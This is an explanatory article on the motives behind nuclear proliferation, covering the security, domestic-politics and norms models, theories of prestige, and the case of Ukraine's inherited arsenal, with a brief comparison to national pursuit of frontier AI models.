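# Nuclear weapons as status symbols, and whether frontier AI has become one

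## Background: who built nuclear weapons, and why the motive is disputed

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945. As of 2026, nine states have nuclear weapons, and most countries with the industry to make them do not. Historians and political scientists disagree about why the nine wanted the bomb. The usual explanation is that they feared a foreign enemy. Other accounts give more weight to the politicians, officials and scientists who gained from a weapons programme at home. Some scholars argue that the bomb was also a status symbol, a visible possession that other governments see as a sign of rank whatever its practical use. People now say that governments want their own powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models partly for status as well.

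### The nuclear-armed states

Eight states have openly exploded a nuclear device, according to the United Nations and the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Israel, the ninth nuclear-armed state, has never acknowledged a test. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states and bars all its other members from acquiring the bomb.

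| State | First test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia (then the Soviet Union) | 1949 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 1974, then 1998 | Never joined |
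| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |

India has two dates because its government called the 1974 device a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and did not test declared weapons until May 1998, about two weeks before Pakistan tested its own.

The arsenals differ greatly in size. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. The United States and Russia held about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. China had about 620 warheads, France 290, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. All these figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to make because governments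 disclose less than they did and the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow declared their strategic forces expired in February 2026. Still, they show that legal rank does not correspond to arsenal size. India's arsenal is about two-thirds as large as France's, but only France is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

Israel's government neither tests nuclear weapons openly nor admits to having them, a policy known as nuclear opacity or ambiguity. It may have conducted one secret test, the "Vela incident" of 1979. No government has officially declared the incident a nuclear explosion, although Our World in Data's *Number of nuclear weapons tests* describes the evidence for one as strong. The political scientist Jacques Hymans lists it as a likely Israeli test in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006).

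South Africa is the only state that built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Its government made six between 1980 and 1989, kept them in pieces at a secret site and scrapped them in 1991 (Sagan 1996, *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*). President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that South Africa had built them because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa, Cuban troops in Angola and the country's isolation. In a crisis, the government reportedly planned to announce the arsenal and, if that failed, to drop a bomb over the ocean in the hope of shocking the United States into coming to its aid.

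Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had nuclear weapons without building any, because Soviet warheads were on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. All three later gave them up. Hymans points out that none of them had operational control of the weapons, so "inherited" describes their case better than "acquired".

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had exploded its first device a little over two years earlier. India did not explode one until seven years after the deadline, so it could join as a nuclear-weapon state only if the members amended the treaty, which takes a majority that includes all five recognised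 nuclear-weapon states.

The other members give up the bomb (Article II) and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civilian nuclear material stays civilian (Article III). They get two things in return. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for it. Article VI commits every member, including the five, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

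Article IV has the side effect of spreading some of the capacity whose military use the treaty forbids, because reactors and trained engineers bring a country closer to being able to make a bomb. Sagan counted 57 states that were running or building power or research reactors in 1996.

Article VI is more contentious. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and states without nuclear weapons have argued ever since about whether this allows the five recognized nuclear powers to keep theirs indefinitely. An early draft at the 2026 review conference said it does not, but the final draft left that out. A sentence about Iran was the last obstacle to agreement, and the 191 parties failed to agree on an outcome document for the third conference in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

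Iran is also the state most likely to test the treaty's exit clause. Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving, according to Diao and Shadati's *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Two months earlier the IAEA had voted to refer Iran's alleged breaches of its obligations to the UN Security Council. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in Iranian society and among those in power. By 23 November, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026), the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee was promising a quick withdrawal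 law once the leadership decided. The Assembly gave military reasons for its appeal, citing repeated threats against the country and the need for a deterrent. The United States and Israel had by then attacked Iran twice in under eighteen months, so the appeal can be explained without reference to prestige.

### Extended deterrence

Many states without nuclear weapons rely on an ally's. Under extended deterrence, often called the nuclear umbrella, a nuclear-armed state promises to protect an ally, if necessary by nuclear retaliation against the attacker. The United States makes this promise to Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies.

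Allies may doubt such a guarantee, because a guarantor that used nuclear weapons on their behalf would have to expect retaliation against its own cities. Cold War strategists asked whether any American president would really risk losing New York to defend Berlin. In his 2006 article *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans argues that if governments reasoned only about survival, even a credible guarantee would not satisfy them, because today's friend may be tomorrow's enemy and a bomb takes years to develop. By that reasoning, every state that could build a bomb should do so. Britain and France did, but West Germany and Japan did not, though they had at least as much to fear from the Soviet Union.

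The doubt has since returned, and Kristensen and Korda report serious concern during 2025 about how far Britain could rely on its nuclear partnership with the United States during Donald Trump's second term. Britain nevertheless tied itself more closely to its ally that year, announcing that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, in which allied aircraft would carry American bombs in wartime.

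Building nuclear weapons while under an ally's security guarantee suggests that a state wanted something besides safety only if its leaders believed the ally would protect them.

### Far more states could build the bomb than did

Hymans opens the 2006 book by comparing two counts. One is the number of states with nuclear weapons, then fewer than ten. The other is the number that could have built them, which he adapts from work by Stephen Meyer and Richard Stoll. To count as capable, a state needed:

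- uranium deposits of its own (until 1970, when an international market opened);
- experience in mining and metallurgy;
- 200 megawatts of electrical capacity;
- domestic production of steel, nitric acid and electronic ignition;
- a heavy construction industry;
- a supply of chemists, physicists and engineers with three years' experience of running a reactor.

On this measure, Hymans reports in the article, only about one capable state in five had built the bomb.

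Forecasters repeatedly overestimated how many states would acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the US government and others predicted between 15 and 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s. Estimates from the 1970s ran as high as 35 by the end of the 1980s, and in the early 1990s many experts thought that Germany and Japan would soon join. The list has barely changed since Hymans's book came out. Hymans listed North Korea as a possible nuclear state that had not yet tested. North Korea tested on 9 October 2006, and no tenth state has followed in the twenty years since.

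The count of capable states is generous. A single large power station produces more than 200 megawatts, and a country could meet every condition on the list without a plant for making weapons-grade uranium or separating plutonium, which is usually the hardest part. Sagan cites a separate 1996 estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme. Most of those thirty had also abstained, so even the lower estimate leaves a gap between the number of countries that could build nuclear weapons and the number that did.

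Hymans doubts that the NPT explains the gap, mainly because the gap was already wide before the mid-1970s, when the treaty and its inspections began to influence governments. The inspections were also too weak to reassure a nervous neighbour. Until the 1990s inspectors visited only sites that a government had declared, and Iraq hid much of its programme from them before 1991. Hymans thinks few leaders ever wanted the bomb much, and he attributes the exceptions to a kind of nationalism that mixes fear with pride. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. It may have stopped some that would otherwise have gone ahead, or the states that signed it may have already decided against the bomb. Hymans grants that case studies show the treaty helped a number of countries along a path away from the bomb, which suggests that both happened.

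A simple security theory does not explain the gap well, since plenty of the states that abstained had dangerous neighbours. A simple prestige theory has the same problem. Nearly every government would like more standing than it has, so if the bomb reliably provided it, there should be far more than nine nuclear states.

### Three models of the motive

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, sorted the competing explanations for why states build nuclear weapons into three models. In the security model, states build the bomb to counter foreign military threats, especially nuclear ones, that they cannot counter by other means. In the domestic politics model, they build it because it serves domestic politicians, agencies or scientists. In the norms model, which Sagan makes a case for, states build or renounce the bomb because of what doing so symbolises about their identity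 and legitimacy.

When Sagan wrote, the security model was close to a consensus. The list of first tests can be read as a chain reaction in which, as the former US secretary of state George Shultz put it, "proliferation begets proliferation". On this reading, the Soviet Union was responding to the American bomb, and Britain and France were responding to the Soviet one, having lost some of their faith in American protection. China had faced American nuclear threats in the 1950s, India had fought a war with China two years before the Chinese test, and Pakistan bordered India.

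But the model fits several cases poorly. India's first explosion came a decade after China's. Defenders of the model attribute the delay to the long technical work, but Hymans asks why India then tested weapons in 1998 and not in 1968, and why South Africa built the bomb when Sweden did not. Each such question has an ad hoc answer, but Hymans objects that the model needs so many of them.

Sagan concludes that each model explains some cases well and others badly. This complicates policy, because a measure that addresses one motive can strengthen another. If fear drives proliferation, the United States should keep its nuclear guarantees strong. But a guarantee depends on a visible readiness to use nuclear weapons, and that readiness weakens the norm against having or using them.

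### Why the question has returned with AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the frontier models. Governments elsewhere have begun to pay for what they call sovereign AI, meaning models, computing power or data that a state builds or controls to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

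Politicians and journalists routinely describe all this as a race between nations. Some governments fund a national model even though their citizens can already rent a stronger foreign one or download open weights for free. This looks like a desire for status, but the other explanations are as serious here as they are for the bomb. A government may fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off, want the military uses, or hope to keep an industry and its jobs at home. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also inexact. Companies build most frontier models, and people use them every day for ordinary work. A leading model can also fall behind within months, whereas a state that has tested a bomb remains a nuclear power for as long as it keeps its weapons.

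## What prestige is, and why a nuclear test can confer it

Politicians use the word "prestige" for anything from fame to military strength. Barry O'Neill, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives it a narrower meaning in *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*, a short essay from the Institute for Advanced Study. A state has quality if it is accomplished. It has a reputation if the other members of its group think it is accomplished. It has prestige if, roughly, each of those members thinks the others think it is accomplished.

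A state can have prestige for its strength without having a reputation for it. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) imagine two observers who both think a state is weak, but who each believe the other thinks it is strong. They add that, in practice, what observers believe about a state tends to match what they think others believe about it.

*Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* (O'Neill, 2006) proposes that a party holds prestige when the group's belief also gives it perceived power in the group. Admiration that gives a state no more influence over the others would not count as prestige.

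### Status, honour and fear

Status is a place in a ranking or a club. Dafoe and colleagues credit O'Neill with a useful distinction between status and prestige, which is that a state can win prestige by its own acts but needs others to grant it status. The two usually rise together where institutions are weak, but they can diverge where institutions are strong. Holding a seat on the UN Security Council, for example, depends little on short-term changes in a country's prestige. The NPT also separates the two, since India's tests could win it prestige but not recognition under the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state.

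Prestige, unlike honour, needs an audience. Barnhart (2013), in *Prestige, Humiliation and International Politics*, gives the example of a soldier who dies alone but still honourably.

Fear is harder to separate from prestige when the achievement is a weapon. Barnhart distinguishes powerful states, which get their way because they can hurt others, from prestigious states, to which others defer freely out of respect. The political theorist Hans Morgenthau instead treated prestige as a reputation for power. If he was right, the prestige of a bomb is little more than its deterrent effect, and the security model can account for it. Barnhart replies that power and prestige can exist separately, and that the Soviet Union had great-power status for most of the Cold War without the respect of others. The example is debatable, because *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of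 International Competition* (Barnhart 2022) describes Soviet feats in space that won a great deal of admiration.

Barnhart also calls prestige positional and zero-sum. The value of a positional good to its holder depends on how many others have it or on who ranks higher. Being the only country to have put a satellite in orbit, for example, stops being a distinction once a second country does it, whereas clean water is just as useful to a country when its neighbours have it too. O'Neill's definition doesn't require prestige to be zero-sum, since everyone could think that everyone admires nine states as easily as five. Dafoe and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a newcomer to a large group takes only a little status from each existing member. In both versions, the members of a nuclear club have a reason to keep others out that is unrelated to their safety.

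### Wanting prestige for itself or for what it brings

A government may want prestige because other governments give way to those who have it, or because it is pleasant to have. Laboratory experiments provide evidence for both motives. Barnhart cites one by Ball and Eckel in which players proposed how to divide a dollar and offered more to people of high status. In another, by Huberman and colleagues, people gave up money for a brief recognition of status that brought them no other benefit.

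Barnhart thinks that leaders, at least, often value prestige for itself, because those who demanded a "place in the sun" for their country rarely went on to list the benefits. This is weak evidence because, as Dafoe and colleagues point out about the records of international crises, people seldom spell out what everyone present already knows. Dafoe and colleagues consider the dispute over whether prestige is valued for itself or for its benefits largely futile. A government that sacrifices money or safety for standing may want the feeling that standing brings, or it may expect deference later, and an outside observer would see the same sacrifice in both cases.

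The difference could still affect what a government would accept instead of a bomb. *Spinning Yarns and Tying Hands*, a set of conference slides by Radzinsky (2015), distinguishes leaders who treat nuclear technology as a sign of status from those who treat it as something to trade for other goals. It also distinguishes leaders who see the technology as a mark of any modern state from those who see it as proof of superiority or a way to recover lost rank. Leaders who see it as a mark of modernity might settle for an invitation into the club, while those seeking superiority or lost rank might listen only to credible people at home. The slides give little evidence for how they classify particular countries, and they place Libya in two categories.

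### Why beliefs about beliefs matter

O'Neill argues that prestige is strategically important when a state wants support from others who would each rather join whichever side more of the others are joining.

Suppose a state wants two neighbours to side with it against a rival. If both do, each gains 1. A neighbour that sides with it alone loses 1.5, because the rival punishes it. A neighbour that abstains gets 0. Each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. If a neighbour puts the chance that the other will join at *p*, its expected gain from joining is

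*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1.5 = 2.5*p* − 1.5

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. Say that both neighbours start at 0.5. The expected gain is then −0.25 and both abstain, even if both privately admire the state. Now the state explodes a nuclear device in public. Each neighbour knows that the other has seen it, expects the other to be impressed, and raises its estimate to 0.95. The expected gain becomes 0.875, and both join.

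The payoffs are the same before and after the test, and neither neighbour had to change its own opinion of the state. If the state had shown the device to each of them privately, both might have been just as impressed, but neither would have had reason to think the other was, and *p* would have stayed at 0.5. But the jump to 0.95 is an assumption of the example. A real test might instead convince each neighbour that the other will turn to the rival for protection, which would lower *p*.

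### Clear lines

O'Neill argues that a nuclear test can shift such beliefs because it crosses a clear line in public. For practical purposes, there is no semi-nuclear weapon. Literacy, by contrast, rises by degrees. If a government raises it from 70 to 80 per cent over twenty years, foreigners may approve, but nobody can say when, or whether, the others became impressed. AI models also mostly improve by degrees. O'Neill adds that a test is easy to notice and symbolises power.

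For evidence, he searched databases of historical studies for achievements that had brought countries prestige. He found colonies, aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, supersonic airlines and space programmes. Some of these have an obvious threshold, such as breaking the sound barrier or reaching the moon. In other cases the threshold was being first, as with the British expedition that climbed Everest, or holding a record, such as for the tallest building or the fastest train.

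The list shows that achievements with clear lines can bring prestige, but not that they bring more than gradual ones, because O'Neill's essay doesn't count either kind. Historians may also write more about spectacular events than about slow improvements, in which case a search of their work would favour clear lines whatever people thought at the time. Nearly everything on the list is also expensive and rare, so people may have been impressed by that rather than by the line. The records are a particular problem because height and speed vary continuously, and only the ranking creates a line. If a ranking is enough, having the highest literacy rate in the world should confer prestige too.

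The Soviet satellite Sputnik is better evidence because it can be compared with a Soviet missile announcement. Thirty-eight days before Sputnik's launch in October 1957, the Soviet government announced that it could send long-range missiles to any part of the globe. The missile mattered far more militarily, but Barnhart reports that the announcement had relatively little effect on the international press. Sputnik was a crude device that Soviet engineers had built in a month to beat the Americans. It weighed 184 pounds and carried a simple radio transmitter with a battery that lasted three weeks. But it was the first satellite, and people around the world could pick up its signal on their radios and understand what it meant without knowing any physics. American officials thought little of it technically but expected it to impress everyone else, which is very close to prestige in O'Neill's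 sense. The CIA had predicted in 1955 that the first nation to launch a satellite would gain "incalculable prestige".

The comparison is better evidence that visibility matters for prestige than that a clear threshold does. Intercontinental range is also a fairly clear threshold, but the public could not watch a missile cross it.

When President Kennedy looked for a way to answer the Soviet successes, Vice President Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, recommended a goal with a clear endpoint: a moon landing by 1966 or 1967, which he identified as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union.

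O'Neill thinks the line between nuclear and non-nuclear explosions also helps to explain why no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The economist Thomas Schelling calls this restraint a nuclear taboo. Oddly, states gain prestige from owning a weapon that they would be disgraced for using, and O'Neill compares them to a society that abhors cannibalism but goes on making large cauldrons. He suggests that the same line supports both the prestige and the taboo. In a war, it gives each side a stopping point that it can expect the other to recognise. The norm against bombing civilians had no such line in the Second World War, and it soon broke down. If O'Neill is right, blurring the line to make the bomb less impressive would also weaken the taboo.

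### When holding back shows more ability

O'Neill also argues that a state can sometimes demonstrate an ability better by not using it. Economists call this countersignalling. *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 1998) explains it using the example of a job interview.

In their example, workers of low, medium and high ability are worth 100, 600 and 900 to an employer. Medium and high workers got good grades at school and can mention them without penalty. A low worker who lied about grades would risk a penalty worth 600. The employer will also see a reference from a former boss, which is always good for high workers and always bad for low ones. Medium workers are equally likely to get a good or a bad one.

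Suppose the employer assumes that anyone who mentions grades is a medium worker, and so values them at 600. A medium worker who keeps quiet will be valued at either 900 or 100, which averages 500, so the medium worker mentions grades. A high worker can count on the reference, and so is valued at 900 for keeping quiet but only 600 for mentioning grades. In a laboratory test with two almost identical games, Feltovich and colleagues found that high types learned not to signal in the game with outside information, but almost always signaled in the game without it.

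Japan may be in the position of the high worker. Its reactors and industry serve as the reference, so foreigners would learn little new about Japanese engineers from a nuclear test. A poorer country without that record has more to prove. The argument works only where the outside evidence is good, because otherwise a country that chooses not to build a bomb looks just like one that cannot. It also doesn't show why Japan abstained, since American protection and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are at least as plausible as explanations.

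### Secret bombs, failed tests and pariah states

A bomb that nobody else knows about has quality in O'Neill's sense but brings neither reputation nor prestige. It may still make its owner safer, as Barnhart notes of secret achievements. South Africa could have gained little prestige from its bombs while they were secret. Secrecy is therefore evidence against prestige as a motive, unless the leaders planned to reveal the bomb later. It is harder to say how this applies to an open secret such as Israel's.

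How much prestige a government loses from a failed test depends on who knows about it, and on whether they know that others know. Dafoe and colleagues make this point about humiliation, which generally hurts much less when the witnesses are unaware of one another. A government loses little prestige if its device fails unannounced in a sealed tunnel. If it had invited the world to watch, it would probably be worse off than if it had never tried, because the clear line between a nuclear explosion and none makes failure as obvious as success. An explosion weaker than planned may not look like a failure, since it is still nuclear and foreign observers may not know how large the engineers meant it to be.

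North Korea's bomb is the hardest case for the definition. Its tests showed other governments that it can build nuclear weapons, and each knows that the others know. But this gives North Korea prestige only if those governments also think that the group as a whole admires the achievement. Barnhart observes that norms against proliferation have called the bomb's prestige into question since the end of the Cold War, much as colonies lost their prestige earlier, and that "rogue states" that pursue the bomb now face sanctions. O'Neill warns that such pressure can backfire, because coercing North Korea and Iran increases the prestige their governments attach to defiance.

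Both claims can be true if the audiences differ. A government's own supporters, or other states that resent the West, may admire what Western governments condemn. But anyone who chooses the audience afterwards can claim that any bomb brought prestige. Dafoe and colleagues recommend that scholars specify which trait a reputation concerns and in whose eyes, and scholars should do the same for prestige.

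Jonathan Mercer doubts that states win much prestige from one another. In *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017), he argues that policymakers judge their own country's prestige by their feelings of pride and shame, and explain other countries' behaviour in ways that give them little credit. On this view, a government that spends money to gain prestige will not get it. Mercer's evidence comes from a single case long before nuclear weapons existed, the South African War of 1899–1902. American officials' predictions about Sputnik count against his argument, although the officials were partly predicting how ordinary people abroad would react, rather than other policymakers. Even if Mercer is right, leaders who wrongly believe that a nuclear test will impress the world still have a reason to hold one.

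## The norms model: the bomb as a sign of what a state is

O'Neill's definition of prestige depends on what a group regards as an accomplishment, but it doesn't explain how the group comes to regard it as one. Scott Sagan's norms model is an attempt to do so. Sagan observes that many histories of nuclear programmes mention prestige but treat it as one more route to influence and security. They don't explain why a nuclear test seemed prestigious in the 1960s and irresponsible in the 1990s.

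### Copying what modern states have

The norms model draws on the new institutionalists, a school of sociologists who noticed that modern organisations tend to resemble each other. They think organisations often just imitate one another, because people share beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like. Competition could also explain the resemblance, because it weeds out bad designs, and so could learning.

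Sagan applies the idea to states. He thinks Malawi, Nepal and Myanmar each set up a national airline because their leaders believed that a modern state has one, not because it was a cheap way to move people or because lobby groups demanded it. Some very small and poor countries have an official science board but few scientists. Sagan argues that weapons can serve the same purpose as flags, airlines and Olympic teams.

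But nearly every state has a flag and only nine have the bomb, so imitation cannot be the whole explanation. Leaders must also have some idea of which states the weapon is appropriate for.

### How powerful states shape norms

Sagan draws on political science to argue that norms spread through power as well as persuasion. Religious and liberal campaigners argued against slavery, but it took the Union army at Gettysburg and British warships off Africa and Brazil to turn their view into an international norm. Fear of retaliation in kind strengthened the norm against chemical weapons, as did military leaders' belief that other weapons worked better.

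The NPT has a similar history. The most powerful states backed it because it served their interests, and Sagan thinks it could not have come about otherwise. Later it began to constrain them too. In January 1995 the Clinton administration gave up its demand for a clause that would have let states leave the planned Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty after ten years. Pentagon officials said American security required the clause, but senior decision-makers had become convinced that the NPT's non-nuclear members considered it illegitimate and that insisting on it could endanger the NPT's permanent extension. This is only partial evidence of a norm's influence, because the administration also wanted the extension and needed those members' support for it.

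### From the nuclear club to the treaty's club

Sagan's central historical claim is that the NPT changed what acquiring the bomb meant. In the 1960s a state that tested a weapon joined "the nuclear club". His main example is France, whose leaders he thinks wanted the bomb mostly as a sign of great-power rank. By the 1990s the respectable club was the treaty's members, and a new nuclear state would have been outside it, in the company of Iraq and North Korea.

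If the meaning of the bomb changed in this way, a government that wanted standing had a reason to abstain. But the change came too late to explain why so many capable states had abstained before the mid-1970s.

It was also incomplete. The treaty still recognized five leading powers as lawful owners of the bomb, and a government could easily take that as proof that the weapon was a mark of rank. India and Pakistan both tested weapons within two years of Sagan's article.

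In the norms model, the same wish for standing can lead a state to build the bomb or to renounce it, depending on the norm at the time. Testing the model therefore requires evidence of the norm that is independent of the state's decision. Sagan's evidence is mainly a contrast between France in the 1950s and Ukraine in the 1990s, but the two countries also differed in many other ways.

### Ukraine's inherited weapons

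In 1991 Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons, the third-largest arsenal in the world. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), a history based on archives and interviews, lists 1,240 warheads on 176 intercontinental missiles, about 600 cruise missiles for 44 bombers, and about 2,600 tactical weapons, which are smaller or shorter-range and meant for the battlefield.

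Sagan thinks that neither the security model nor the domestic politics model predicts Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear arsenal. Ukraine was in dispute over Crimea with Russia, a powerful neighbour with a history of expansion, and several prominent scholars argued that only nuclear weapons could protect Ukraine. Its politicians also had domestic reasons to keep the arsenal. Support in opinion polls for keeping it rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to 36 per cent in March 1993 and as much as 45 per cent that summer. Leonid Kuchma, who was prime minister and then president, had run a missile factory. Yet in November 1994 the Ukrainian parliament, the Rada, voted overwhelmingly to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and the last warheads left in 1996.

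In 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, it tried to join the NPT, but Moscow blocked it. That July the Rada declared sovereignty and pledged, by 355 votes to 4, that Ukraine would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. After independence its leaders agreed to send the tactical weapons to Russia by mid-1992 and to eliminate the rest by 1994. President Leonid Kravchuk suspended the transfer for some weeks, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads, but the transfer still finished on time.

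The Rada then took a harder line, and in November 1993 it approved only part of the planned cuts and rejected the obligation to join the NPT. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would receive fuel for its power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads. The Rada voted to join the NPT that November. On 5 December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

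### How the treaty influenced the decision

Sagan argues that the treaty's norms affected the outcome in four ways:

- Ukrainian politicians first renounced nuclear weapons to strengthen their claim to independence from Moscow. After that, anyone who wanted to keep the arsenal had to justify breaking an international commitment, and even many of the hawks argued only for keeping it temporarily.
- Ukrainian officials wanted international prestige, but the latest states to have or seek the bomb were "rogue states" such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Many officials argued that renunciation was now the better way to gain standing.
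- The United States and its NATO allies convinced Ukraine's leaders that keeping the weapons would do serious economic damage. Sagan calls this pressure critical, and adds that the treaty made it easier for those governments to coordinate their threats and offers and to make them credible.
- Ukrainians could accept American money for dismantling the weapons as help in keeping a promise. Without the treaty, it would have looked like a foreign government buying their arsenal.

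The economic pressure is awkward for the norms model, because a poor country might give in to it without caring what anyone thought of its identity. Ukraine had hyperinflation and needed large loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had the most influence. Sagan answers that the pressure itself depended on the norm, and Budjeryn supports him. She reports that in December 1991 nobody in Washington seriously feared an attack from the new states. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, even welcomed the spread of weapons outside Russia at first, as a way to break up the Soviet arsenal and protect the new states' independence. American policy turned against the spread mainly because officials feared for the NPT, whose members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend it.

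### What Ukrainian leaders wanted

Budjeryn's research also makes Ukraine's decision less puzzling than Sagan suggests. She finds that few Ukrainian leaders ever wanted a permanent deterrent. Russia maintained the warheads, and a Ukrainian designer of missile guidance systems told the government in 1992 that it could not even add a button to block a launch without Russian agreement. Keeping the weapons would have tied Ukraine to Russia when it was trying to break away. The diplomat Volodymyr Vasylenko argued that year that Ukraine could not be fully independent as a nuclear power.

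By the time support in the polls reached 45 per cent, the 2,600 tactical weapons had been in Russia for about a year, so more than half of the original arsenal was already gone. Opinion may also have turned again before the Rada voted. Gwara Media's *73% of Ukrainians support idea of restoring Ukraine's nuclear weapons* (2024) cites a mid-1994 survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in which 50 per cent wanted a nuclear-free Ukraine and 30 per cent wanted nuclear weapons. The pollsters may have asked different questions, but it is not clear that the Rada defied the voters.

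Ukrainian politicians did insist that they owned the weapons. Budjeryn (2014), in *Looking Back*, argues that this began as a demand for equality with Russia, which was claiming to be the Soviet Union's only nuclear heir. Many observers took Ukraine's claim of ownership for a bargaining tactic to get money and guarantees. In September 1991, Vyacheslav Chornovil, a leader of the independence movement, called Ukraine a "rightful heir" to Soviet weapons and said in the same statement that it would eliminate them. When Kravchuk later urged the Rada to accept the January 1994 deal, he stressed that Ukraine had negotiated it as an equal partner of Russia and the United States.

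The wish for status led Ukrainian politicians to hold on to the weapons for longer, but it also made the weapons easier to give up once the negotiations had brought some recognition. American diplomacy unintentionally encouraged the delay. Western delegations came to capitals they had previously ignored and asked first about nuclear weapons, and some leaders there concluded that anything so important to the United States must be worth keeping.

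There is still good evidence that the treaty mattered. Nobody disputed that Ukraine had inherited the Soviet tanks and aircraft on its territory. Its claim to the nuclear weapons had the same legal basis, but the NPT had only two categories, nuclear-weapon states and everyone else, and Ukraine's claim to own weapons it did not control fit neither. Kazakhstan, which had also inherited Soviet missiles, argued for temporary nuclear status because the Soviet Union had tested weapons on Kazakh soil and testing is one of the treaty's criteria. Even governments that thought the treaty unfair to them argued in its terms. The comparison with tanks is imperfect, since Washington and Moscow had reasons to care more about nuclear weapons regardless of the treaty.

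Budjeryn concludes that the three states disarmed partly because of "the kind of states they wanted to be". She also thinks Ukraine would probably have disarmed without the NPT, but more slowly and at greater cost to the United States.

### Does security come first?

Sagan concedes that the security model best explains the largest number of cases, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan. Using different models for different states is plausible, but researchers may then be tempted to choose a model for each case after the event. Sagan criticises supporters of the security model for starting from a decision and working backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it, but a supporter of the norms model could work backwards to a norm just as easily.

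Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, goes further and argues that norms and domestic politics depend on security. He grants that Ukraine might have seen the bomb as a mark of high status if the norms of the 1950s had still prevailed. But he thinks the new norms could take hold only because they didn't conflict with Ukraine's security. Many Ukrainians did not regard Russia as an enemy, and the Budapest Memorandum gave their government the assurances it wanted.

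The assurances are a weak part of this argument. Budjeryn finds that they were essentially the same as those the United States had offered in 1992, so they do not explain why Ukraine joined the NPT in 1994 and not earlier. Ukraine's leaders also put little faith in them. After the signing, Kuchma said that if Russia went into Crimea, "no one will even raise an eyebrow". Farago could make a better case from the arsenal's dependence on Russia. If the weapons offered little protection, Ukraine lost little security by giving them up. Kazakhstan also fits his view well, because its president agreed to join the NPT just after signing a collective security treaty with Russia.

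Farago's main example is Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini, who took power in 1979, considered nuclear weapons contrary to Islam and froze the nuclear programme he had inherited from the Shah. Iraq invaded in 1980 and later used chemical weapons, while many foreign governments kept helping Iraq. Iran restarted the programme in 1984 and bought centrifuge designs and 400 centrifuges from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In 1988 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, told the Revolutionary Guard that moral teachings are not very effective once a war becomes serious.

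This is good evidence that a norm can give way in a war. But Khomeini's objection was religious, whereas Sagan's model concerns norms that states share. The international norm against chemical weapons failed in this case because powerful states did not enforce it, which is consistent with Sagan's view that norms need the support of powerful states.

Farago also uses "security" very broadly. He counts North Korea's 1994 agreement to freeze its programme as a security decision because the regime needed economic help to survive. He suggests that South Africa's government destroyed its bombs for security too, to keep them from groups it distrusted at home. If security covers economic aid and domestic rivals, it is hard to imagine a nuclear decision that would count against his argument.

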